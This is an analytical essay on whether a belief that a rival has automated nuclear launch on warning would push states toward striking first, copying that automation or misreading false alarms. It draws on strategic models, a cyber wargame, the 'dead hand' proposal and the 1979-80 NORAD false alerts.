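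In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to AI Frontiers, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets, with AI helping to track them and assign them to weapons. A rival might infer that a military that trusts software at this pace will soon trust it with nuclear weapons too, but the inference is weak because speed adds much less against targets that planners chose long before. A nuclear power should worry more about the US drones that circled over Iran to find and destroy hidden missiles before their crews could fire them. A country that relies on mobile nuclear missiles for its second-strike capability could reasonably fear the same treatment, whether or not the US had automated any part of its nuclear forces.

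Confusion about a rival's system sometimes starts with the word "automated." *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russia's long effort to build an "automated" command system for its forces and weapons. In Russian military usage, "automated" usually means that computers help people do a job, while "automatic" means that the machine does it alone. A translator who misses this distinction could make a computer network for staff officers sound like a machine that commands forces by itself. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, has published an analysis in which AI would help judge the scale and source of an attack and quickly develop a response. A worried reader could easily mistake this decision support for a system that acts on its own.

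### What officials and analysts have written about each other

*Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) is the best collection of Chinese writing on this subject. It translates passages by Chinese academics, policy experts and military officers, who disagree about how far other countries have gone in automating their nuclear systems. One passage says that the main nuclear powers have "not yet explicitly promoted AI applications in nuclear warfare systems". Another says that the nuclear powers' command systems rely more and more on deep learning. A third, which comes closest to a belief in automation, says that many countries have partly automated nuclear warning, command and missile targeting, and that people would find it hard to step in and stop a false alarm. It does not name the countries or claim that any of them has automated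 the launch itself.

The passages on the United States that Su and Yuan selected are mostly about money, talent, technology policy and decision aids for commanders. None describes an American system that launches nuclear weapons without a human decision. If Chinese experts had widely believed in such a system by 2023, it would probably have appeared in these passages. Su and Yuan also find that the Chinese authors generally agree that AI should only assist in strategic command and that humans should make the final decision.

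Chinese experts worry more about American AI finding their missiles than about automated launch. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University which argued that AI had increased Chinese and Russian fears of the United States tracking their mobile launchers. The report argued that AI could be dangerous merely by making a country's ability to retaliate less credible. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) finds that Chinese analysts see the use of AI in parts of the US nuclear command system as a threat to China's ability to retaliate. They expect China to respond by making its missiles more mobile and better at getting through defences. These beliefs about American nuclear AI could affect what China does, but they are not about automated launch.

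Some of these opinions also originated in the West. Su and Yuan say that one passage by two Chinese military analysts follows a 2019 article by the scholar James Johnson. Saalman notes that Chinese academic writing on the subject draws on Western, particularly American, work. A Western scholar may therefore speculate about what AI could do in nuclear command, a Chinese analyst may repeat the speculation, and another Western scholar may cite the Chinese analyst as evidence of what China fears. Both sides would then appear to have reached the same judgement independently.

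Evidence about American beliefs comes from more official sources but is no more alarming. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, as Richter and Tom summarise it, describes a Chinese force that could fire back before the first warheads explode. This posture, called launch on warning, leaves room for a leader to decide. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended in 2021 that Washington seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The recommendation suggests concern that the two countries might let machines authorise nuclear use, rather than a belief that they already had. Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018), a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings, found a fairly conservative Chinese interest in using AI to improve existing military systems.

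Less information is available on Russian beliefs. A summary of the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) describes many debates about AI and nuclear weapons as "infected with fears of the worst possible scenarios". It gives the example of an error in an AI-enabled system, or an attack on one, triggering a nuclear war. The summary also mentions Russian concern that drones using AI could attack nuclear forces or their command systems. Officials in Washington and Moscow have for years described each other's military AI as a threat, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the other side has automated its launch decision.

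No public statement from any of these three governments shows that it believes a rival has automated launch on warning. The claim that such a belief could be destabilising comes mostly from Western authors. Shanahan warns of this, and *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), suggests that fear of being left behind may push states towards automation or launch on warning. Both are plausible conjectures about how governments would behave. Secret intelligence assessments might be more pessimistic than officials' public statements, but that possibility is not evidence that they are.

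Experts can also give a rival conflicting accounts of what exists now. Yuan wrote in 2026 that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into NC3, only months after Shanahan reported seeing no evidence that any of them intended to do so directly. The two writers may define the boundaries of NC3 differently, but a planner who wanted to believe the worst could cite Yuan alone.

### Would a leader ever hand over the decision?

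Few officials seem to believe in automated launch, perhaps because the case against it is so strong. AI Frontiers also points to leaders' confidence in their own judgement, and to laws and institutions. A US defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to order a launch. An American president who proposed handing the decision to AI would face a public outcry, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

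This is a good reason to think that automated launch is unlikely, but a less convincing reason for a rival to stop worrying. A government can change a law or break it. Beijing cannot count on American public opinion to prevent a secret programme, because voters cannot object to something they have not heard of. A Chinese planner can also point to Americans who have publicly called for a US dead hand, even though Washington has not adopted their proposal.

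An autocrat who wants to keep control may still trust a machine more than his generals. While he is alive and can reach his forces, he will want to decide for himself whether to launch. But if he is planning for an attack that kills him, he has to leave that decision to his officers or to a machine. Officers who can launch without him might also use that power in a coup against him while he is alive. A machine would not create that risk, though it might start a war by mistake.

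That reasoning supports automated retaliation more than automated launch on warning, unless the leader also expects to lose his missiles in the first strike. His rival would have to judge how frightened he was, probably during a crisis in which the rival had just given him new reasons for fear.

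## Whether the belief leads a state to strike first or to copy its rival

A government that believes its rival has automated nuclear launch might attack before the system can fire, or it might automate its own launch in response. Both responses come from fear that the rival will launch first.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two states that both want peace could frighten each other into war. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a homeowner goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to. The homeowner can see this and so has a reason to shoot first.

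Schelling tested this intuition with numbers. He gave peace a value of 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering such an attack −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He assumed that either side might attack irrationally or by mistake. If that risk is 20 per cent on each side, a state can expect 0.64 from waiting and 0.4 from attacking, so both sides wait. Both sides attack only if the risk exceeds 50 per cent, when attacking becomes the better choice.

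In this version, fear of the other side's fear does not make an attack more likely. Either the basic risk is high enough to make one side attack, or both sides can see that it is not. Fear spirals only when it changes how likely each side is to attack by mistake. For example, a nervous homeowner may shoot a burglar without deciding to, which makes the burglar more nervous, and that frightens the homeowner further.

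A state's warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber. A state that fears attack will set its system to accept weaker evidence of one, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to respond to a false alarm. Its rival then has more reason to fear attack and may also start accepting weaker evidence.

Automated launch on warning is an extreme case of this trade-off, because nobody can reject the alarm. A state that believes its rival has such a system has more reason to fear a mistaken launch but less hope of catching the rival by surprise. Schelling noticed that the first effect makes striking first more tempting, while the second makes it less so. He even suggested that a state could benefit from improving its enemy's warning system, because the state would then be less tempted to attack and the enemy would have less to fear from it.

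### When striking first would pay

A simple model shows which effect is likely to be larger. Let *w* be the chance that the rival launches if one waits, *L* the damage from that launch, and *R* the damage from the rival's retaliation after one's own first strike. A state that cares only about limiting damage to itself should strike first only if

*wL* > *R*

The figures below are illustrative, with *L* set at 100.

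| What the state believes | *w* | Expected cost of waiting (*wL*) | Cost of striking first (*R*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People control the rival's launch | 2% | 2 | 60 | Wait |
| The rival has automated launch on warning | 10% | 10 | 95 | Wait |
| The rival has automated launch on warning, but an attack on its sensors or links would disable it | 10% | 10 | 5 | Strike |

In the second row, the risk of waiting is five times as high because no officer or leader can stop a false alarm from causing a launch. But a first strike would be a real attack, and the system would respond by launching missiles that might otherwise have been destroyed in their silos while a leader hesitated. The belief makes waiting look more dangerous, but it makes striking first look even worse. Against a rival under human control, a first strike would be the better choice only if the chance of a launch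 were above 60 per cent, and that threshold rises to 95 per cent against the automated rival.

The result holds under fairly large changes to the figures. If the state expects ten crises, each with a 10 per cent risk of launch, the chance of at least one launch is about 65 per cent. The expected loss from waiting is then 65, still less than the 95 from striking. If the state instead thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that its rival has automated, the expected loss is 3.6 from waiting and 67 from striking.

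A state that fears its rival's automated launch system therefore has little reason to strike first unless it also believes it could escape most of the retaliation.

### Blinding the system

A state might think it could escape retaliation if it believed the rival's missiles depended on a machine with a few known inputs. The state could blind the satellites and radars with cyberattacks, jamming or missiles, or cut the links that carry the launch order. If this reduced the damage from retaliation to 5, as in the last row of the table, striking first would do the state less harm than waiting.

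Belief in automation raises the expected harm of waiting from 2 to 10. Without that increase, the state would not strike first even if it expected retaliation of only 5. The belief may also make the rival look easier to disarm, because an attacker may imagine that a machine stops when it loses its data, whereas people who lose their screens can telephone each other, wait, or follow sealed orders.

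If the blinding attack fails, the damage from retaliation is still 95. On these figures, a first strike reduces expected damage only if its chance of success is above about 94 per cent. But in a crisis so severe that the state put the chance of a rival launch at 50 per cent, the strike would need only even odds of success. A first strike therefore becomes more tempting in a severe crisis, when intelligence is likely to be poor.

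If the belief is false, the state may attack the wrong target. Suppose that people control the rival's launch and can still send orders to submarines and surviving missiles by other routes. The attacker then suffers retaliation of about 60 instead of the 5 it expected. It has also started a nuclear war to avoid a danger whose true expected loss was 2.

Attacking a real automated system could be just as dangerous, because the attacker can't know how the system is programmed to respond when its data disappear. If the system ignores missing data, an enemy can disable it by cutting off its data. If it treats missing data as a sign of attack, jamming or a power failure might make it launch. Automated launch on warning would have no second check like the Soviet Perimeter system's explosion sensors.

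Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state could try to deter a stronger enemy by declaring in advance that any attack on its homeland defences would trigger automated nuclear escalation. If the enemy believed this, it would have to leave the sensors in those defences alone, but it might bomb them if it thought the declaration was a bluff.

Attacks on sensors could also cause inadvertent escalation, for example if a state bombs a radar that its enemy uses for both air defence and nuclear warning. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, quotes the nuclear policy analyst James Acton, who thinks both sides in a war between the United States and China or Russia could have strong reasons to attack such equipment. If the side that loses its radars believes its enemy's missiles will launch without further discussion, it may conclude that a nuclear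 attack is minutes away.

According to the article, an enemy would be more tempted to attack deliberately if a network had a few large command hubs, because the enemy could be more certain of the damage. Inadvertent escalation would be more likely if the network mixed nuclear and conventional traffic. In the article's assessment, attacks that make leaders distrust their data are the most dangerous. A belief that the rival has connected its sensors directly to its missiles could increase the danger of deliberate attack by suggesting that there is a single hub worth hitting.

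### What the comparison leaves out

In the model, *w* is a fact about the rival, but in practice it partly depends on what the state itself does. Moving missiles, raising alert levels or probing the rival's networks can all increase the chance of a launch. Backing down or explaining an exercise can reduce it, but the model includes neither.

It also leaves out the state's own ability to retaliate. Shanahan warns that incentives to strike first in a crisis would be stronger if a state had AI that could track mobile missiles and submarines and also automated its decisions or launches. A government facing such a rival would worry that if it waited, it could lose the weapons it relies on for deterrence. The danger would then come mostly from the tracking, and automation would add to it by leaving less time to respond.

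Finally, leaders do not act only to minimise expected damage. They may refuse to use nuclear weapons first even when striking would reduce it, or panic and attack when waiting would. History gives some reason to expect restraint, since preemptive wars almost never happen, according to a 1995 article by the political scientist Dan Reiter that Horowitz and colleagues cite. But no past leader has faced a rival with automated launch on warning.

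### A wargame with 580 players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides the best experimental evidence on blinding a nuclear rival. It reports a wargame about cyber weaknesses in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), played by 580 people in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and a national laboratory, as well as online. The players were not told that the enemy had automated its launch, so the results bear on the model's logic but do not directly test the effect of believing that it had.

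Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and the players learned that it was considering using nuclear weapons first.

The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber exploit that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period. Another learned that the enemy had such an exploit against it. A third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither.

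| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 0% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 0% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% | 0% |

In the second scenario, 9 per cent of all teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the exploit. Teams that had been told only of their own weakness did not strike, though they had the most to fear. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Confidence in the exploit was more dangerous than uncertainty about cyber vulnerabilities, which Schneider and colleagues conclude created no immediate incentive to strike first.

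This is roughly what the simple model would predict. The enemy's nuclear threat was the same for every team in the second scenario, but only some teams thought they could prevent retaliation. Still, about four in five of the teams with an exploit and no vulnerability did not use nuclear weapons. One player reported that the group had "overruled and impeached" its head of government for wanting to use them. The 115 teams were divided into four groups, so each rate of nuclear use reflects the choices of only a handful of teams, and the difference between 21 and 11 per cent is weak evidence.

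The players were much more willing to attack the enemy's command system than to use nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the exploit-only teams and 92 per cent of the teams with both conditions used the exploit. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without the exploit planned a similar cyberattack. Many players saw this kind of attack as less escalatory because it was covert. Nineteen teams combined it with plans to attack the enemy's nuclear forces by other means, such as air strikes or special forces.

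That is worrying if a loss of data might trigger the enemy's missiles, because a cabinet could approve the cyberattack as a cautious alternative to bombing without ever discussing that risk. The game could not show what would have happened next, because the teams had no live opponent. The exploit in the game was also probably much more powerful than a real one would be, so the game may overstate how often a government would have such an option.

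Many of the vulnerable teams responded in another way, by planning to delegate launch authority or automate launch so that a cyberattack could not prevent retaliation. One wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another told lower-level commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to inform the enemy. Schneider and colleagues do not give an overall rate for these choices, and the examples come from written plans, so it is hard to know how many teams would have carried them out.

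A state that trusts its forces to retaliate without orders from the capital has less reason to strike first. But if commanders are allowed to launch after an attack on a computer network, a network fault mistaken for an attack could start a nuclear war.

### How copying would develop

Copying a rival's posture would take longer than a first strike, and a government could do it without deciding to go to war. It would start with fear of losing the ability to retaliate. If the rival might launch without a political decision, the usual signs of an approaching war might not appear. A government could expect to lose its leaders, communications or missiles before it understood what was happening.

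A state that believes its rival has automated nuclear launch would probably raise its alert level first, because it can do this quickly and reverse it later. Crews might stay with their missiles, bombers might prepare to take off, and submarines might leave port. These steps protect the forces, but they still need an order to launch. If the government also fears that its leaders will die before giving that order, it can delegate launch authority. If it then worries that subordinates might hesitate, disobey or also die, it may consider automated launch.

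The rival may respond with an alert of its own, as in any security dilemma. If it had kept people in charge of its launch decision, it might reconsider whether that was still safe. The frightened state's response to a false belief could then lead the rival to automate its launches, making the belief true.

Schelling's analysis explains why both sides might end up worse off even if both act rationally. Each side gains security from a more sensitive warning system, but the other side bears much of the risk of a false alarm. Both would be safer if they relaxed their systems together. But they would struggle to enforce such a deal, because a system's sensitivity depends partly on how long its owner will wait to be sure, and nobody can observe that in advance.

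Still, a state can protect itself without copying its rival. Automated launch on warning does not help the rival find submarines at sea. A state whose missiles can survive an attack can wait, even if its rival can launch faster, and a state without such missiles can build more mobile missiles or better communications. A state would have reason to copy its rival only if it thought these alternatives were too slow, too expensive or likely to fail.

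### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the case for automation, arguing that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond to an attack. They quoted a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might give only six minutes' warning. They also worried that stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before being detected.

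Lowther and McGiffin considered four options. The United States could make its forces more likely to survive an attack, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could put similar weapons close to its enemies, in the hope that shared danger would lead them to negotiate. The fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry one out.

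Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, described the system in more detail:

1. Soon after taking office, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each.
2. Several algorithms of different designs would assess the warning data. If they disagreed, a person would have to step in.
3. In manual mode, the system would show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack, and the president would decide.
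4. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest earlier choice and authorise the response itself.

In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy. The purpose would be to encourage restraint.

Despite the name, this system is very different from the Soviet Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions and, in most accounts, for a human crew. In automatic mode, the American system would respond to incoming weapons, which makes it automated launch on warning. Lowther and McGiffin say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority because the president would have chosen the responses in advance. But the president would not have judged whether the alarm was real, and in automatic mode no one would have to judge that before the system responded.

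Requiring the algorithms to agree would catch some errors, but fewer if they all relied on the same satellites or had learned from the same simulated attacks, because they might then make the same mistake. Lowther and McGiffin point out that the existing system collects plenty of data for training, but none of it comes from a real nuclear attack.

The announcement would also lead the enemy to believe that American nuclear launch is automated. It is meant to deter an attack by raising *R* in the model, but it would raise *w* as well, and an enemy that thought it could blind American satellites would have a new reason to try. The threat works best against an enemy that believes the system would not launch by mistake and would survive an attack.

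### What critics objected to

*Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted the proposal's "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system. Two months after the first article, Lowther acknowledged in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that the reaction had been mostly critical. He said the provocative title was meant to attract readers and the argument was more nuanced. The first article did call AI "no panacea" and left open which option Washington should choose. But a foreign analyst looking for signs of American intentions might remember only the title.

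O'Brien (2019) gave the most detailed reply in *Whither Skynet?*, denying that the new Russian weapons had changed the balance. Over a long distance, Russia's Avangard hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give a president more time, though its target would be harder to predict. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could threaten coastal cities but not the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington since the Cold War. American submarines at sea could still retaliate.

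O'Brien's objection to the machine itself is stronger, because it would hold even if Lowther and McGiffin were right about the weapons. An enemy would try to feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy the sensors once fighting began. The 2019 proposal mentioned a computer's success at the board game Go, but a Go program always has the exact position of every piece. A launch system in a conventional war might lose half its data and have to determine whether a nuclear attack was the cause. If its designers made it wait when the data were unclear, it would lose much of the speed that was supposed to justify it.

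O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, backup communications and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight. The president could also give submarine crews sealed orders to follow if the government were destroyed. All of these would address the fear of losing the ability to retaliate, and none requires a machine to judge whether an attack is under way. The sealed orders would still delegate some authority, which carries its own risks.

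Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is limited evidence of copying. They cite Perimeter as a precedent and believe that it still operates, but they mainly want to respond to faster and less visible weapons. They do not argue that America needs automated launch because Russia has it. Their case shows that fear of losing the ability to retaliate can lead to automation without any belief that the rival has automated first.

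### Why a secure arsenal limits copying

Michael Horowitz centres his argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* on this fear. He argues that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. Such a state gains little from a faster launch and still risks an accident. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than the United States.

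If he is right, copying should usually stop when it reaches a state with a secure arsenal. The United States could believe that North Korea had automated its launch and still see no reason to do the same, because US submarines would survive any North Korean attack. Two states without secure arsenals would not have this reason to stop. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, similarly says that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

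A government's response depends on how secure it feels, and AI could change that even if its forces remain safe. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make mobile missiles or submarines easy to destroy. To disarm a country with mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track all of them at once, send their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they moved. Finding submarines would take huge numbers of sensors, and underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. Leaders who believed the more alarming forecasts might still automate their own nuclear launch.

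Horowitz writes that it is hard to make "a strong empirical claim, or even a weak one" this early. He thinks the type of government matters, because autocrats may distrust their officers. States may also overestimate a new technology before they have much experience with it. A secure arsenal makes a state less likely to copy its rival, but it still might.

The American response to Perimeter fits his argument. According to Lowther and McGiffin, once the United States learned of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. That would have reduced the fear behind Perimeter, but they give no date or source, so their account is uncertain. It is clearer that the United States did not copy Perimeter by building a dead hand of its own.

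## How the belief changes the reading of a false alarm

A government that has no plan to strike first or to automate its own launch still has to decide what its alarms mean. An officer who sees missiles on a warning screen weighs the report against how likely an attack seemed beforehand. That estimate depends partly on what the government believes about its rival.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a state's sensors detect 99 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of quiet periods (all figures here are invented). If the chance of attack in any period is 1 in 10,000, ten million periods would contain 1,000 attacks, and the sensors would detect 990 of them. The 9,999,000 quiet periods would produce 9,999 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of all alarms would be real.

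Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same calculation in one line:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

P(attack) is the prior, the estimated chance of an attack before the alarm sounds. Suppose the state comes to believe that its rival has automated launch on warning. The state now thinks a fault in the rival's sensors could trigger a launch, so it raises its prior to 1 in 1,000. With that prior, the same alarm from the state's own sensors means about a 50 per cent chance of a real attack.

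A tenfold rise is a lot to attribute to machine error. If each period is a day, the rise implies a mistaken launch roughly every three years, and a system with that error rate would have only about a 3 per cent chance of running for a decade without one. The rise is easier to justify if the rival has just switched the system on, or if the two countries are close to war and there is more activity for the system's sensors to misread.

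A second sensor can undo much of the belief's harmful effect on how a false alarm is read. In the table, the radar has the same error rates as the satellite, and its errors are independent of the satellite's.

| Prior chance of attack | Satellite alarm, radar not yet in range | Satellite alarm, radar sees nothing | Both report an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% | 99.9% |

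The belief about the rival matters a great deal until radar could have detected any missiles, and hardly at all after that. On Blair's timings, the wait for radar is ten minutes or more for missiles from Russia. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan may not have that long.

Better software could reduce false alarms, but it would also make each remaining alarm more credible. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. If such a tool cut false alarms in the example by a factor of ten, each remaining alarm would have a 50 per cent chance of being real at the lower prior and a 91 per cent chance at the higher one. Officers would also have less practice at rejecting false alarms.

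### How two warning systems can feed each other

Suppose the first state puts the chance of attack at 9 per cent after an alarm and orders its bomber crews to start their engines. The rival detects this and thinks such an alert is ten times as likely just before an attack as at other times, so its own prior rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A false alarm in its system that night would now look 50 per cent likely to be real, so it readies its missiles as a precaution. The first state sees this, also considers it ten times as likely just before an attack, and raises its estimate from 9 per cent to 50 per cent.

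The first state has mistakenly counted its own alarm twice. The rival readied its missiles in response to the bombers and would have done so whether or not it planned to attack. Its alert was therefore no evidence of an attack, and the estimate should have stayed at 9 per cent. But the first state would have to know why the rival had acted to see this.

A belief in automated launch makes the loop more dangerous. The first state may fear that once its bombers are airborne, the rival's system will classify them as an attack and launch automatically. It then has to treat its own precaution as a reason to expect missiles.

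Independent sensors, or an officer who notices that the reported attack is too small to make sense, can stop the loop before the first alert. Extra time allows the state to cancel an alert before the rival has seen much of it. The state can also contact the rival directly to explain that a computer fault caused the alert, but this helps only if the rival believes the message. In 1976, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a secret protocol on urgent nuclear messages, which the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) made public.

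### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that in the 18 months to June 1980, American duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four cases went up to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers. None reached the final level, which would have included the president.

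Four serious alarms in 547 days is about 0.7 per cent a day, seven times the rate in the example. At that rate, an alarm would mean a 1.3 per cent chance of attack at the lower prior and 12 per cent at the higher one. The belief still raises that chance, by a factor of about nine, but from a much lower base than in the example.

The four alarms had different causes. In October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and triggered a warning of a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles for training, and one seemed at first to be heading towards North America. The other two alarms came from computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that analyses warning data.

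On 9 November 1979, a test scenario got into NORAD's live display and, according to the National Security Archive, put 1,400 Soviet missiles on the warning screens. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at other command posts saw that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. They judged the alarm false in under six minutes. By then fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Brown found the episode reassuring because people had overridden the computer.

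He was less reassured the following June. His memo to Carter, the US Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), reports that on 3 June a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, then 200. Within two minutes the command had sent its bomber crews to start their engines. Other false readings followed, including one at the Pentagon that showed 220 missiles as having already landed. It took 32 minutes to end the conference. On 6 June the false readings returned, and the crews started their engines again.

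A faulty chip had been inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have contained only zeros. Hart and Goldwater write that officers recognised the error because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Three screens showing missiles would have looked like strong confirmation if the numbers had matched, even though all the data had passed through one faulty device.

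The bomber alert was much closer to automatic than any decision to launch was. The duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of attack, and he did so on 6 June while NORAD was running the suspect equipment to reproduce the fault. Afterwards, the command told him that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings. Hart and Goldwater thought the early alert was prudent because the bombers had only minutes to escape, but it is also the step that a rival can see.

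Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, may have come close to recommending retaliation. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes the story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later director of the CIA. In Gates's account, an aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. The aide rang again a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, and said that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the call to November 1979, the Arms Control Association to June 1980. The story is second-hand, but it shows how much can depend on a few minutes' delay.

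Luck mattered too. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* points out that the Soviet Union was test-launching 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. The chance of a test during any half-hour alarm was only about 1 in 300, but a test would have removed the officers' best reason to doubt the alarm, which was that the sensors detected nothing.

These incidents are evidence that a false alarm can produce a real alert, but not that the Soviet Union responded with an alert of its own. When reporters asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and set off a "chain reaction", an unnamed official replied that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The National Security Archive says it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the November alarm before newspapers reported it.

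### Brezhnev's message and the American reply

Four days after the November alarm, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Carter an oral message from Leonid Brezhnev. The US secretary of state passed on the text (Vance, 1979). Brezhnev wrote of his "extreme anxiety" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow such an incident. He had read that neither Carter nor the defence secretary had been told, and concluded that the world could be on the brink "without the knowledge of the President". He wrote that such errors had to be ruled out, "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

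No warning system could meet that standard. The message is more useful as evidence of what Brezhnev believed. He accepted that a computer had failed but said that people had made the decisions that followed. He complained that junior officers had acted without their leaders, so the message cannot show how Moscow would have reacted to a system with nobody in charge. It does show that he took a fault in his rival's warning system seriously and responded with a diplomatic note.

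Many American officials doubted that Brezhnev's anxiety was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". NATO was due to decide in December whether to put new American missiles in Europe. The US State Department's *TNF* (1979), a cable to the allies, warned that Moscow might use the false alarm to undermine the plan. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed in a US State Department memo (1979). He noted that false alerts were not rare and asked whether Washington would not be concerned about a similar one in the Soviet Union.

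Shulman lost the argument. In its reply, delivered three weeks after Brezhnev's message, the US government called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that its forces were under reliable control. The Soviet government answered that its concern had been "profound and natural". Brezhnev could have been both worried and eager to embarrass NATO. But if the two governments could not calmly discuss an alarm that was already over, a phone call during one might not have settled much.

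Moscow responded to the 1980 alarms both publicly and privately. The Soviet news agency TASS, quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*, said the world had been "on the brink of a nuclear war" and that American missiles might have flown a few minutes later. In private, Dobrynin asked the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, about the alerts. According to Shulman's (1980) record of their meeting, in *US-Soviet Relations*, Muskie replied that computer signals could not create a danger of war without human judgement, and they moved on to arms control.

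Bartholomew (1980) made the same point within the State Department in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, comparing the warning computer to a burglar alarm that played no direct part in decisions to retaliate. This was the main American reassurance in both years. A Soviet leader who believed that the United States had automated launch on warning would have had no reason to accept it, and would have seen the same three-minute fault as three minutes in which a machine could have started a war.

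### RYAN and the search for signs of attack

The Soviet computer program VRYAN was part of a wider intelligence operation, usually called RYAN, that began in 1981. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. He set no matching objective to look for evidence that the United States was not preparing one.

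Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he had not believed an attack was coming and that his station had ignored Moscow's demands until it became clear that headquarters was serious. The station then sent reports that he thought might have added to the alarm. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a cycle in which inflated reports made Moscow want more.

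Bayes' rule shows why such reports are dangerous. If an officer would send a worrying report whether or not an attack was coming, the report is worthless as evidence. Suppose analysts in Moscow nevertheless double their estimate of the odds of an attack after each of five such reports. A prior of 1 in 10,000 would rise to about 1 in 300. After a satellite alarm, they would then put the chance of attack at 76 per cent, when it should be 9 per cent.

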